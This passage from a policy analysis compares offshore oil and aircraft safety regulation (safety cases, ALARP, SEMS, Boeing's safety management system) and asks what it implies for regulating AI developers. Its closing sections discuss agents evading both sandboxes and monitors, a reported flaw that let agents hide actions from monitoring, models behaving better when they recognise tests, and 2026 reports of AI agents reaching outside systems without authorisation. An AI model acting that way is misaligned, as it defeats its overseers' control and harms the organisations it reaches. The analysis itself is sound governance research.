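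According to *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Cullen's central recommendation was that the operator or owner of every offshore installation should have to prepare a safety case and submit it to HSE for acceptance. The government transferred responsibility for offshore safety from the energy department to HSE.

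A safety case covers major accidents. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the current rules, define these to include fires, explosions and losses of well control that could kill or seriously injure people on board. Suppose a platform has a gas compressor close to its living quarters. The operator must recognise that a leak could cause an explosion, and assess how likely that is and how many people it could kill. It then describes the gas detectors, shutdown valves and blast walls that limit the danger, the procedures for working on the compressor, and the audits that check whether crews follow them. An independent verifier examines the equipment that safety depends on, and may not review anything it has been responsible for.

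HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005* lists four reasons for finding a safety case deficient: the management system is unlikely to keep the company within the law, the audit arrangements are too weak, the risk assessment is too poor to support decisions, or the company could still reasonably do more to reduce the risk. The fourth reason allows HSE to reject a thorough, well-written safety case because the platform itself is not safe enough.

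According to the CSB (2016), the federal board that investigates chemical accidents in the United States, acceptance means that the company has proposed good practice for the hazards it identified. The company, not the regulator, remains responsible for the platform's safety, and the regulator can hold it to what it wrote. The company must also keep the safety case up to date. If adding a second compressor would change the basis on which HSE accepted the case, the company would have to wait for HSE to accept a revised version before installing it, according to guidance in *Health & Safety* from the industry body OEUK.

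### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The courts explained the phrase in a 1949 case about a coal mine, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. A company must take a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble required would be grossly disproportionate to the risk the measure would remove.

As an invented example, suppose the compressor has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of causing an explosion that would kill 20 people. Better gas detectors would halve that chance, preventing an average of 0.005 deaths a year, or 0.1 over the platform's remaining 20 years. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £200,000.

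An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject detectors that cost £600,000 and bring a benefit worth £200,000. Under ALARP, the operator would probably have to install them, because a cost of three times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. It could refuse to spend £10 million, which is fifty times the benefit. The law doesn't set the multiple at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so HSE and the operator may have to argue about costs between these two figures.

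This nearly reverses the US nuclear backfit rule, which puts the burden of proof on the regulator. A British oil company has to show that a further precaution would not be worth taking. The result depends heavily on the company's estimates, so HSE needs staff who can tell whether those estimates are right. If the operator had put the chance of an explosion at 1 in 20,000, the benefit of the detectors would have fallen to £20,000, and they would have cost thirty times as much as they were worth.

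### The American invitation

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) regulated US offshore safety and also collected the government's offshore oil and gas revenue. Two studies around 1990 suggested that its detailed rules led operators to concentrate on compliance instead of looking for risks. One was by an expert committee, whose advice the Transportation Research Board (TRB) later summarised. The committee stressed that operators were primarily responsible for safety and that MMS should make them more aware of it.

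In 1991 MMS proposed a safety and environmental management programme, which would require companies to analyse hazards, control changes to equipment, train workers and audit themselves. According to MMS (1994), many commenters urged the agency to delay regulation and let the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, write a voluntary standard. API published Recommended Practice 75 in 1993. MMS then promised not to regulate for two years while it tracked how many companies adopted the standard.

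MMS and industry groups surveyed operators in January 1996. The groups represented 95% of operators and 99% of production (Crow, 1996, *Watching Government New slant on safety*). Companies were making progress with their plans, but MMS (1996) wanted another year of data before deciding whether the approach worked. It had little evidence yet that offshore crews were using the plans. It interviewed 20 companies and asked about the programme during routine inspections.

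MMS reported in *Safety and Environmental Management Program (SEMP) on the Outer Continental Shelf (OCS)* (1997) that the "vast majority" of operators were developing and carrying out plans in earnest, so it kept the programme voluntary. It expected worse performance from companies that declined to take part, and warned that "their opportunities to explain their poor performance to MMS will increase." MMS planned to rank operators, spend more time with the worst and consider past performance when it set fines. Good performers with a full programme could ask to meet some rules in other ways. These measures gave MMS some leverage, most of which it would use only after a company had performed badly.

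Participation then appears to have fallen. Operators responsible for 98% of offshore production reported having a programme in 1998, compared with about 60% in 2006. In 2009 only 54% of operators had one, and some of those programmes left out parts of the standard. These figures come from *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), published by BOEMRE, the agency that replaced MMS that year.

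The decline may be smaller than it looks. The 2009 figure counts companies instead of production, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier figures. BOEMRE also stated in the same document that every high-activity operator already had a programme. These companies presumably produced most of the oil, which is hard to reconcile with the 60% figure. Companies reported their own participation, and some may have stopped responding.

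A company could also join without doing much. The standard consisted mostly of recommendations about what operators "should" do. One was to reduce risks "where unacceptable", but the CSB points out that each company could decide for itself what was unacceptable.

### Why the mandate stalled

MMS had reserved the right to make the programme compulsory, but it repeatedly put off doing so. In the 1990s it was gathering data, and in 2003, according to industry comments, it still considered the voluntary programme successful. When it raised the idea of a mandate again in 2006, it received only eight comments. Four favoured a comprehensive requirement. The other four preferred to keep the programme voluntary, although three of them would accept a partial mandate as a second choice. MMS took three more years to propose a rule.

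MMS based the proposal in *Safety and Environmental Management Systems for Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas* (2009) on a study of 1,443 incidents from 2001 to 2007, including 476 fires and 41 deaths. Safety device failures caused only 25 of the incidents involving production facilities, so hardware inspections would have missed most of the causes. MMS linked most of the incidents to operating procedures, equipment maintenance, hazard analysis or the management of changes, and it proposed to make only those four parts of the standard compulsory. But these categories are broad enough to fit almost any accident, so the study was better evidence of a management problem than of how many accidents the rule would prevent.

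The Offshore Operators Committee, an industry group whose members included BP, compared the proposal to a hurricane: "Both are disruptive to operations and are costly to recover from!" It also argued that voluntary programmes were working and let each company fit its programme to its own culture, while extra record-keeping would not protect anyone. Most of the comments MMS received were also in favour of keeping the programme voluntary.

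Some commenters suggested a mandate only for operators with poor records. BOEMRE later rejected this because an operator's past record does not determine its risk, as the NRC had learned at Davis-Besse.

The comment period closed in September 2009. MMS had still not issued a final rule when the Macondo well blew out seven months later.

### Deepwater Horizon and the compulsory rule

BP was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico from the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by Transocean, when a blowout on 20 April 2010 killed 11 people and caused an enormous oil spill. In October BOEMRE made all 13 sections of the industry standard compulsory. MMS had proposed requiring only four parts. Operators had a year to comply with the new rule, known as SEMS (safety and environmental management systems).

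BOEMRE can cite a company that breaks the rule, fine it if the violation threatens harm, and restrict or revoke its right to operate if the problems are serious and pervasive. It estimated that a small operator starting from nothing would pay $147,000 to set up a system and $80,000 a year to maintain it. It had raised its estimates after most commenters considered the earlier ones far too low.

It argued, correctly, that only a mandate could get every operator to adopt a system. But BP, as one of the largest producers in the Gulf, was almost certainly among the high-activity operators that already had a programme, so a failure to adopt one doesn't explain the Macondo blowout. The CSB found that BP and Transocean had adopted some modern safety practices as company policy but failed to apply them at the well. BP's risk matrix for Macondo covered problems such as a stuck pipe but not a blowout.

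The new rule therefore mostly brought in smaller companies, while the disaster had happened to BP, a large company that probably took part in the voluntary programme. Requiring every company to have arrangements like BP's would not have fixed BP's own. Similarly, the leading AI developers have already published safety frameworks, and a law that merely required every developer to have one would not fix any flaws in theirs.

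Several official investigations recommended that the United States go further. The presidential commission on the spill called for something like a British safety case, at first for very deep water and other high-risk areas. In May 2010, the Interior Department had promised such a requirement for floating drilling rigs. The European Union passed a law in 2013 broadly based on the British system, but the United States kept SEMS and added to it.

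The additions, called SEMS II, came in April 2013 from the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which had taken over offshore safety in 2011. The first rule let companies use their own qualified staff as auditors. According to BSEE's *Latest SEMs News*, the second rule brought in outside audit firms, which had to be accredited. It also gave workers the authority to stop dangerous work and required companies to have a plan for employee participation.

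Even so, the CSB concluded in 2016 that SEMS was inadequate for preventing major accidents. SEMS had no goal like ALARP (reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable"), so a company could complete every required activity without reducing its risk much. A staff draft of the CSB's report, *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), added that BSEE's audit findings suggested a culture of minimal compliance in the Gulf.

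Companies usually have to undergo an audit every three years. BSEE's *SEMS successes, challenges and recommendations based on analysis* covers the third round, from mid-2017 to mid-2020. Auditors found more deficiencies at operators with older installations in water less than 200 metres deep than at those working mainly in newer deepwater fields. This result probably helps BSEE find neglected equipment, but it is less useful for judging the chance of another disaster like the one at Macondo, a deepwater well belonging to a large company.

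The rule has also fallen behind the industry's own standard. It adopted the 2004 edition of Recommended Practice 75, but API issued a new edition, *Safety and Environmental Management System for Offshore Operations and Assets*, in December 2019 (API, 2019). In July 2025, BSEE listed an update to the rule, called SEMS III, on its regulatory agenda (BSEE, 2025). In February 2026, it instead proposed revising its 2023 rule on well control and blowout preventers, the devices that seal a well in an emergency (BSEE, *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf*, 2026).

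### Comparing the accident records

From 2004 to 2009, when SEMS was still voluntary, US offshore workers died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked. The legal scholar Weaver reports that the presidential commission considered regulatory differences the most likely explanation. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but it is weak evidence about safety cases in particular.

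These years include neither Piper Alpha nor Deepwater Horizon. The MMS study found an average of about six deaths a year in US waters. At that rate, it would take almost two years to match the death toll of Deepwater Horizon and more than 28 years to match that of Piper Alpha. In ordinary years the death rate mostly reflects accidents during routine work such as lifting and construction. Losses of well control, the kind of accident that destroyed Deepwater Horizon, made up only 10 of the 1,443 incidents. The total could therefore have fallen sharply while the danger of a blowout grew.

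No accident on a British offshore installation has been as deadly as Piper Alpha since safety cases became compulsory, but this too could be luck. If the law had had no effect and such disasters happened on average once every 30 years, Britain would still have had about a one in three chance of avoiding one between 1993 and 2026.

The European figure also combines several countries, including Norway, whose system differs from Britain's. Britain changed its regulator and its law at nearly the same time, so even a clear fall in British accidents after 1992 would not show how much the safety case contributed.

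In the United States, environmental violations are a rough measure of performance under the voluntary programme. Inspectors recorded 2.4 violations for every 1,000 production components they checked in 2001, 2.0 in 2005 and 2.4 in 2007, and MMS saw no improving trend. But these figures combine participants with non-participants, and after 2010, unlike in the chemical industry, every operator was a participant, which left no other group to compare them with.

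### Safety cases as paperwork

The strongest evidence that a safety case can become mere paperwork comes from military aviation. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that competent work on the safety case should have revealed the danger. Instead, the people involved had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe, and had used the safety case to document that assumption.

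Peter Wilkinson, an offshore safety expert whom the CSB quotes, believes that much of the value of a safety case comes from preparing it, because a company has to identify its hazards and review how it designs and runs an installation. Most of this value is lost if the people preparing it already believe the installation is safe. The finished document may even do harm by reassuring people who would otherwise have kept looking for hazards.

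Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and to involve the people who operate the equipment more in writing them. The Nimrod also lacked an independent regulator, which is an important part of the offshore system. The Ministry of Defence both owned the aircraft and oversaw their safety, whereas HSE does not own oil platforms and can keep one shut. A regulator in HSE's position can still accept a bad safety case, but it has less reason to do so than one that owns the equipment.

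The Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation, Endorses Wrong-Headed British 'Safety Cases'* objects that the British system is essentially self-regulation because it leaves too much of the difficult work to oil companies. The CSB disagrees, since the regulator sets the goal, reviews the company's case and checks that the company does what it promised. Which description fits better depends on the regulator's staff. According to the National Academies, the presidential commission found that MMS had too few people with the expertise to enforce even its existing rules. In 2006 commenters had already warned that MMS might not have the resources to approve a plan for every operator. If an agency in that position had to decide whether to accept safety cases, it would either delay safe projects or approve documents it didn't understand. An AI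 regulator with too few experts would have the same problem with safety cases for AI models.

Voluntary programmes can also produce paperwork. Before Macondo, BP and Transocean had written sound policies that no law required, and no regulator had to check whether crews followed them. The CSB does find box-ticking under the compulsory US rule for onshore refineries and chemical plants, but it blames the rule's design, which requires companies to complete activities such as a hazard analysis but not to reduce the risk they find.

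## Aircraft manufacturers: from a voluntary to a required safety management system

Aircraft manufacturers resemble AI developers more closely than the owners of power plants or oil platforms do, because manufacturers design new products and know far more about them than the government does. In 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve each new aircraft design, required every airline to have a safety management system but left it voluntary for manufacturers. The FAA extended the requirement to manufacturers in 2024, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people.

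### The four parts of the system

According to the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), the rule that made this change, a safety management system has four parts. Safety policy sets out the company's safety aims and who is responsible for them. Risk management means looking for hazards, assessing them and reducing the serious ones. Assurance means checking that these measures work, and promotion means training staff and keeping them informed. Requiring a company to have such a system is management-based regulation.

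In an example from the FAA, a technician assembles an aircraft with a factory tool without noticing that it is out of calibration. Later, an airline's pilots report minor but repeated problems with the controls, and the airline tells the manufacturer. Through its risk management process, the manufacturer traces the fault to the tool. It then corrects the calibration, inspects its tools more often and sends maintenance instructions to every airline that may have an affected aircraft. Assurance would mean checking afterwards that the tools stay accurate. The manufacturer learns of the fault only because the pilots know they should report small problems and don't fear punishment for doing so, which policy and promotion are meant to ensure.

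### Airlines first

In 2009 the FAA asked whether it should require airlines, manufacturers, repair stations and others to have safety management systems. An expert panel later quoted Boeing's reply in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. Boeing supported the idea in principle, but thought it would bring only small benefits to its own safety and compliance. It hoped that companies would adopt the systems voluntarily, "obviating the need for regulatory action".

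In 2010, Congress ordered the FAA to require safety management systems at airlines, and the FAA left other companies, including manufacturers, out of the rule to meet the deadline. It issued the rule in 2015, and by 2018 every airline covered had an acceptable system. Manufacturers got a voluntary programme in 2017, although a committee that included industry representatives had recommended a requirement for them in 2014. By October 2023, 30 design and production companies had joined the programme, but the FAA had accepted the systems of only five. Some of the 30 may have joined only because Congress had already ordered a requirement for manufacturers.

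Boeing's commitment to a safety management system was only partly voluntary, because it was part of a December 2015 settlement in which the company also agreed to pay $12 million to resolve FAA enforcement cases. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor reading by pushing the nose down. Boeing was still developing its safety management system at the time, so the crashes are weak evidence about whether a finished system would have caught the flaw. The FAA accepted the system in 2020.

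In December of that year Congress told the FAA to require the systems at companies that hold both a type certificate, which approves a design, and a production certificate, which allows them to manufacture it. The law also required a confidential way for employees to report hazards. The resulting rule took effect in May 2024 and gave existing manufacturers six months to submit a plan and three years to implement the system, so the duty does not fully apply to Boeing until May 2027. European manufacturers have had a similar duty since March 2023.

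### What the panel found at Boeing

The same 2020 law ordered the expert panel, whose members included specialists from NASA and the FAA. The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024, while Boeing was in the voluntary programme. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by the company and two unions, and held over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff, each at least an hour long. Confidentiality agreements kept Boeing's proprietary information out of the published report, so outsiders can't check much of the evidence. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded.

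Boeing's written procedures matched the FAA's framework and the international one, but many employees did not know the safety management system's purpose or their role in it. Boeing had revised its main manual with no explanation except "Major Rewrite". It measured how many employees had completed the training, but not whether they had learned anything. It also still ran its older safety processes separately, and employees at every level doubted that the new system would last.

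Boeing's reporting channels were also weak. Employees doubted that Speak Up, the company's online portal, was anonymous and preferred to report concerns to their managers, who did not consistently enter them into the system. A manager who set an employee's pay could also investigate that employee's complaint.

Boeing had detailed procedures for using its safety management system to judge product safety, but none for deciding which business decisions affected safety. Product safety accounted for only about 4% of its executives' annual bonuses for 2022. The lack of procedures for business decisions is relevant to AI developers, whose riskiest choices may include how soon to release a model and how many people to assign to testing it.

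The panel also found that Boeing's training had become more practical each year and that a scheme in which trained employees taught their colleagues was working well. In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

These findings are good evidence that Boeing's system was weak, but they do little to show that it was weak because it was voluntary. The panel did not study any manufacturer with a mandatory system, and a large company could neglect a mandatory system too.

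### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, seven weeks before the panel reported, a door plug blew off a new 737 MAX 9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The plug filled an unused exit. The aircraft landed safely, with eight minor injuries.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, traced the failure to Boeing's factory. According to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), workers had opened the plug on 18 September 2023 so that others could repair rivets, and they closed it the next day without its four bolts. Boeing's procedure required a record of the removal, but nobody made one, and as a result the plug was not inspected.

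The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) found that Boeing had known for at least ten years that its staff were not following this procedure properly. The assurance part of a safety management system should detect such a persistent, documented problem, but Boeing's voluntary system did not identify the risk. The NTSB called the system inadequate and noted that it had no formal FAA oversight and was still being developed in 2023, three years after the FAA had accepted it.

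The accident also complicates the case for compulsion, because neither Boeing's voluntary safety system nor compulsory government oversight caught the missing record. The FAA was already supposed to enforce Boeing's manufacturing procedures. It had accepted the company's attempts to correct this one, but they hadn't worked. The NTSB found that the FAA's inspections, audit planning and records were too poor to reveal that the same problem kept recurring.

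### Boeing employees who work for the FAA

The FAA does not have enough people to check every part of every aircraft, so it delegates much of the work. Over 1,000 Boeing employees inspect parts, witness tests and approve designs on the FAA's behalf. In this role they must follow the FAA's policies and act independently of Boeing, but Boeing pays them.

Boeing reorganised this unit after the crashes to protect its members from pressure. The FAA panel thought the new structure was better, but found that the company could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. Some unit members said their managers had treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns. FAA staff also described cases where their own managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the delegated employees and the FAA's oversight team, without consulting either.

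The FAA depends on these employees for information as well as labour. Its staff had asked them to report on matters outside their authorised work, such as how Boeing controlled its suppliers. Experienced people were leaving both Boeing's unit and the FAA team that oversees it. An AI regulator would probably face a similar difficulty, since the people best able to test a new model usually work for its developer. The regulator could delegate the tests to them but would need to stop the developer from deciding their pay and promotion.

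### What the FAA can withhold

Despite this dependence, the FAA has considerable leverage because Boeing can't deliver an aircraft without its approval. After the MAX crashes, the FAA grounded the model for nearly two years. It also took back Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to fly, for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022.

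The FAA gradually returned Boeing's authority to certify aircraft. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). This was a sensible test because the FAA could compare Boeing's results with its own on similar aircraft from the same factories. AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* reports that the results were comparable, and Boeing regained full authority in July 2026. But Boeing's staff knew the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, so they may have been more careful than usual.

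The FAA can also refuse to approve a design. It did not certify the MAX 7, a smaller version of the aircraft, until August 2026. According to the FAA (2026), the review took almost a decade, and the agency carried out or directly checked important work on flight controls and safety assessments and required design changes.

### The production cap

In January 2024, after the door-plug failure, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month, a cap that Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production to 42 planes* (2025) called unprecedented. The cap was meant to make Boeing put quality ahead of speed. To produce more, Boeing had to convince FAA inspectors that its factories could do so safely.

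Such a limit is expensive for a manufacturer. Airlines pay the full price only on delivery, according to American Machinist's *FAA Approves 737 MAX Rate Increase*, and Boeing had nearly 6,800 MAX orders outstanding in October 2025. It had wanted for years to make 50 a month, so a limit of 38 would delay payment on up to 12 aircraft every month. The FAA sought fines of $3.1 million for safety violations around the time of the accident, much less than the price of one aircraft.

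However, the original cap of 38 jets a month held production down for perhaps six of the roughly 21 months it was in force. The Associated Press story *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* (2025) reported that production in 2024 fell well below the cap because of the investigations and a strike that stopped work for almost eight weeks. Boeing reached the limit only in the second quarter of 2025, and the FAA raised it to 42 that October. The cap probably influenced Boeing for longer than those six months, because managers knew throughout that they would have to show the FAA improvements in their factories before they could expand.

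The increases since then have followed the same pattern. Boeing tested its factories at 47 aircraft a month before passing a final FAA review in May 2026, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. By September, slow wing production had delayed Boeing's plan to stabilize at that rate, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. Boeing is also opening a fourth MAX production line. In November, Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* that the company still had to complete an FAA audit before starting deliveries from that line.

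A production cap has advantages over the complete shutdown that the NRC imposed on Peach Bottom, because the regulator can apply it without closing the business and relax it in steps as evidence accumulates. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer might be a limit on how many customers could use a new model until the developer had passed an inspection. The FAA can cap Boeing's production because it already licenses that production.

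### Changed conduct or better documents?

Boeing's experience supports the paperwork objection that Haddon-Cave's review raised about safety cases. The FAA had accepted the company's system, but many employees didn't understand it. A mandate could easily produce the same result. For example, Congress required each manufacturer to have a code of ethics stating that safety is its highest priority, and a company can comply by writing one sentence. The panel also doubted that the FAA had the staff to oversee the new duty effectively.

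Evidence that these systems prevent accidents is thin. The FAA put the cost of the 2024 rule at $47.4 million a year and did not quantify the benefits. It described the evidence from its voluntary programmes as "anecdotal". One participant, for instance, said its managers now acted on serious risks within hours. The FAA also reviewed 248 accidents at charter and air-tour operators between 2015 and 2019, and judged that a safety management system could have mitigated 39 that caused deaths or serious injuries. But in hindsight it is easy to imagine that a better process would have caught the cause of an accident. One commenter objected that the FAA's accounts of accidents at single-pilot businesses did not show that a safety management system would have helped. Airlines' experience with compulsory systems is also inconclusive, because commercial accidents had already been falling for decades.

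There are signs that Boeing itself has changed. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said in May 2026 that the main MAX factory could not reach 57 aircraft a month, a rate the company had once hoped for, "with our current safety and quality processes". In Khaleej Times' *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (2026), the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft business said that the safety management system now helps decide when to raise production. The panel had found no procedure for using the system in that sort of business decision. These are the company's own statements, but the FAA (2026) also cited eight months of data showing consistent production quality. The NTSB's chair was more reserved in June 2025, saying that Ortberg had made many safety improvements but needed to make more (OPB, 2025).

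Most of this happened before the deadline for the compulsory system, while Boeing needed the FAA's permission to build more aircraft and to certify its own. The production cap and the loss of certification authority therefore probably contributed more than the 2024 rule. The new leadership may also have contributed, although Boeing replaced its senior managers because of the accident.

The mandate could still help, because it covers manufacturers that never volunteered and gives the FAA a formal basis for inspecting systems it previously oversaw only loosely. It also requires companies to tell one another about hazards, as in the example of the faulty tool, and this sharing works poorly if only some companies take part. FAA inspectors will have to judge whether employees actually use the systems. The panel found that inspectors had no clear measures of success for this and recommended that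 the agency and the industry develop some together.

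## Whether AI developers' risks can be estimated well enough to regulate by them

Estimates of AI risk may be good enough for some regulatory purposes and not others. Some aviation safety rules require a catastrophic failure to be less likely than one in a billion per flight hour, and nobody can calculate a figure like that for an AI model. But the NRC uses its risk estimates for several purposes, and choosing where to send inspectors takes much less precision than deciding whether a plant may test its emergency diesel generators less often.

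### What the nuclear method relies on

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has an accepted list of accidents, failure rates for equipment, a stated level of tolerable risk, and a record of near misses to check its calculations against. Critics of comparing AI to nuclear technology point out that AI has far more uses and a less certain future. Hatz (2025) replies in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it shows which policies won't transfer to AI.

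There is no agreed list of possible AI accidents to analyse, only lists of broader dangers. Developers' frontier safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them, mostly use broad categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have federal agencies set common hazard levels, partly modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards. But even a common category is much vaguer than a design-basis event. An engineer can calculate what happens when a pipe bursts and one pump fails to start, but "loss of control" doesn't specify a sequence of events to calculate.

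AI developers' risks are hard to estimate partly because it is hard to define the system being assessed. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) explains that safety engineers begin by defining a system's boundary and operating conditions. An AI agent that can write software, open accounts and call on other models may change both the boundary and the conditions while it works.

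Failure rates are an even bigger problem. Engineers can divide a power supply into generators and breakers and combine the failure rates of the parts. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that a neural network doesn't divide up this way and can find ways to fail that its designers never considered. Unlike a diesel generator, it might also find a way around its safety systems.

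This makes it dangerous to treat layers of protection as independent. Suppose a sandbox (an isolated environment for running a model) stops 99% of escape attempts and a monitor detects 99% of them. One attempt in 10,000 would succeed unnoticed if the two were independent, but the figure would be close to one in 100 if whatever lets an agent out also lets it hide from the monitor. The worry is realistic because the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

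There is also no accepted level of tolerable risk for AI. The NRC's safety goals compare a plant's danger with the other risks of death faced by people living nearby, but an AI model has no equivalent group of people. OpenAI's leaders have proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a shared capability limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would base the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures. Even with a perfect measure of capability, a regulator would still have to decide how much danger was acceptable.

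### Probabilistic risk assessment without failure rates

Wisakanto and colleagues try to keep the rigour of PRA while replacing its failure rates with structured judgement. Assessors first define the system and the setting in which people will use it. They then search for hazards under four headings: the model's capabilities, its knowledge, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could harm. They imagine each item at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They also consider harm from mistakes separately from harm that occurs when a model succeeds at something nobody wanted.

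Next, the assessors trace a pathway from a property of the model to the people it would hurt. They estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card, which decision-makers weigh alongside other evidence.

Wisakanto and colleagues mention the hazard of spear-phishing, in which a model helps an attacker write deceptive messages tailored to each victim. The pathway below starts from that hazard, but its later steps and all its numbers are invented.

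| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year to use the model for phishing against water companies | 10 | 100 |
| Chance that the model's safeguards fail to stop an attempt | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance that an employee then gives away a password | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance that the password leads to a dangerous disruption of the water supply | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Dangerous disruptions per year | 0.0001 | 1 |

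Each estimate spans one order of magnitude, but the result ranges from once in 10,000 years to once a year. Either extreme requires every estimate to be wrong in the same direction, so a middle figure of about once a century is a more reasonable guess. Even so, the NRC's middle band for changes to a plant is only a factor of ten wide, and a regulator could not apply a limit that fine to this pathway. The regulator would also need to know how many of these attacks would have succeeded without the model, which is just as uncertain.

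The pathway is more useful for comparing precautions. If water companies required a physical security key as well as a password, the last probability might fall a hundredfold. The number of disruptions would then fall a hundredfold too, whichever estimate in the range was correct. Halving the failure rate of the model's safeguards would only halve the number of disruptions. A regulator could therefore learn that the best precaution against this hazard was outside the developer's control, without knowing how often the accident would happen.

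Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately cover many hazards roughly instead of a few precisely, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This approach is sensible for finding neglected dangers, but the total risk it estimates is weak evidence that the actual risk is below a limit, because the estimate leaves out any pathway the assessors missed.

### What tests can tell a regulator

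Tests could narrow some of these ranges, but they mostly show the least a model can do. If a model fails to carry out a cyberattack, it may be incapable, or the testers may not have found the right way to prompt it. Researchers also struggle to keep their tests hard enough. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete, and by 2026 the strongest models had exceeded what its tests could measure. A regulator that wants proof of safety needs an upper bound on what a model can do, which these tests don't provide.

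Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the true figure. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track this behaviour and set thresholds at which it would block further progress. Developers can also check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

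### The incidents of 2026 as near misses

Real events could help check the tests. In 2026, AI agents that developers were training or testing repeatedly reached outside systems without authorisation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was the most severe case OpenAI had seen.

According to Știrile ProTV's *53 de imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT, divulgate de agenții OpenAI*, a person briefed on the matter estimated in mid-September that OpenAI had identified about two dozen incidents. By late September, OpenAI, independent researchers and Australia's prime minister had together disclosed more than 15. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, a review it expected to take months. Mills (2026),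 in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources as saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

These figures don't measure the same thing. One incident can affect several organisations, and Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control* quotes OpenAI's caveat that some of the organisations it notified might conclude the contact was harmless. The tens of thousands include unsuccessful attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, as well as real-world events. Most had caused no known harm.

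Calculating a rate also requires the total number of test runs, and Mills's sources said only that AI companies conduct hundreds of thousands or more. If 20,000 of 800,000 runs had gone wrong, the rate would be 2.5%, and if 80,000 of 200,000 had, it would be 40%. Both rates fit the description, and neither accounts for the incidents outside testing.

The public incidents don't give a monthly rate either, because their timing reflects when somebody found them. Agents entered an Australian government portal in June, but the prime minister announced it only in September. Two months after the first disclosure, OpenAI was still trying to establish the full scope of its agents' activity, according to *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026). *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026)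 describes further attacks that outside researchers found and nobody had disclosed. The count was therefore incomplete by an unknown amount.

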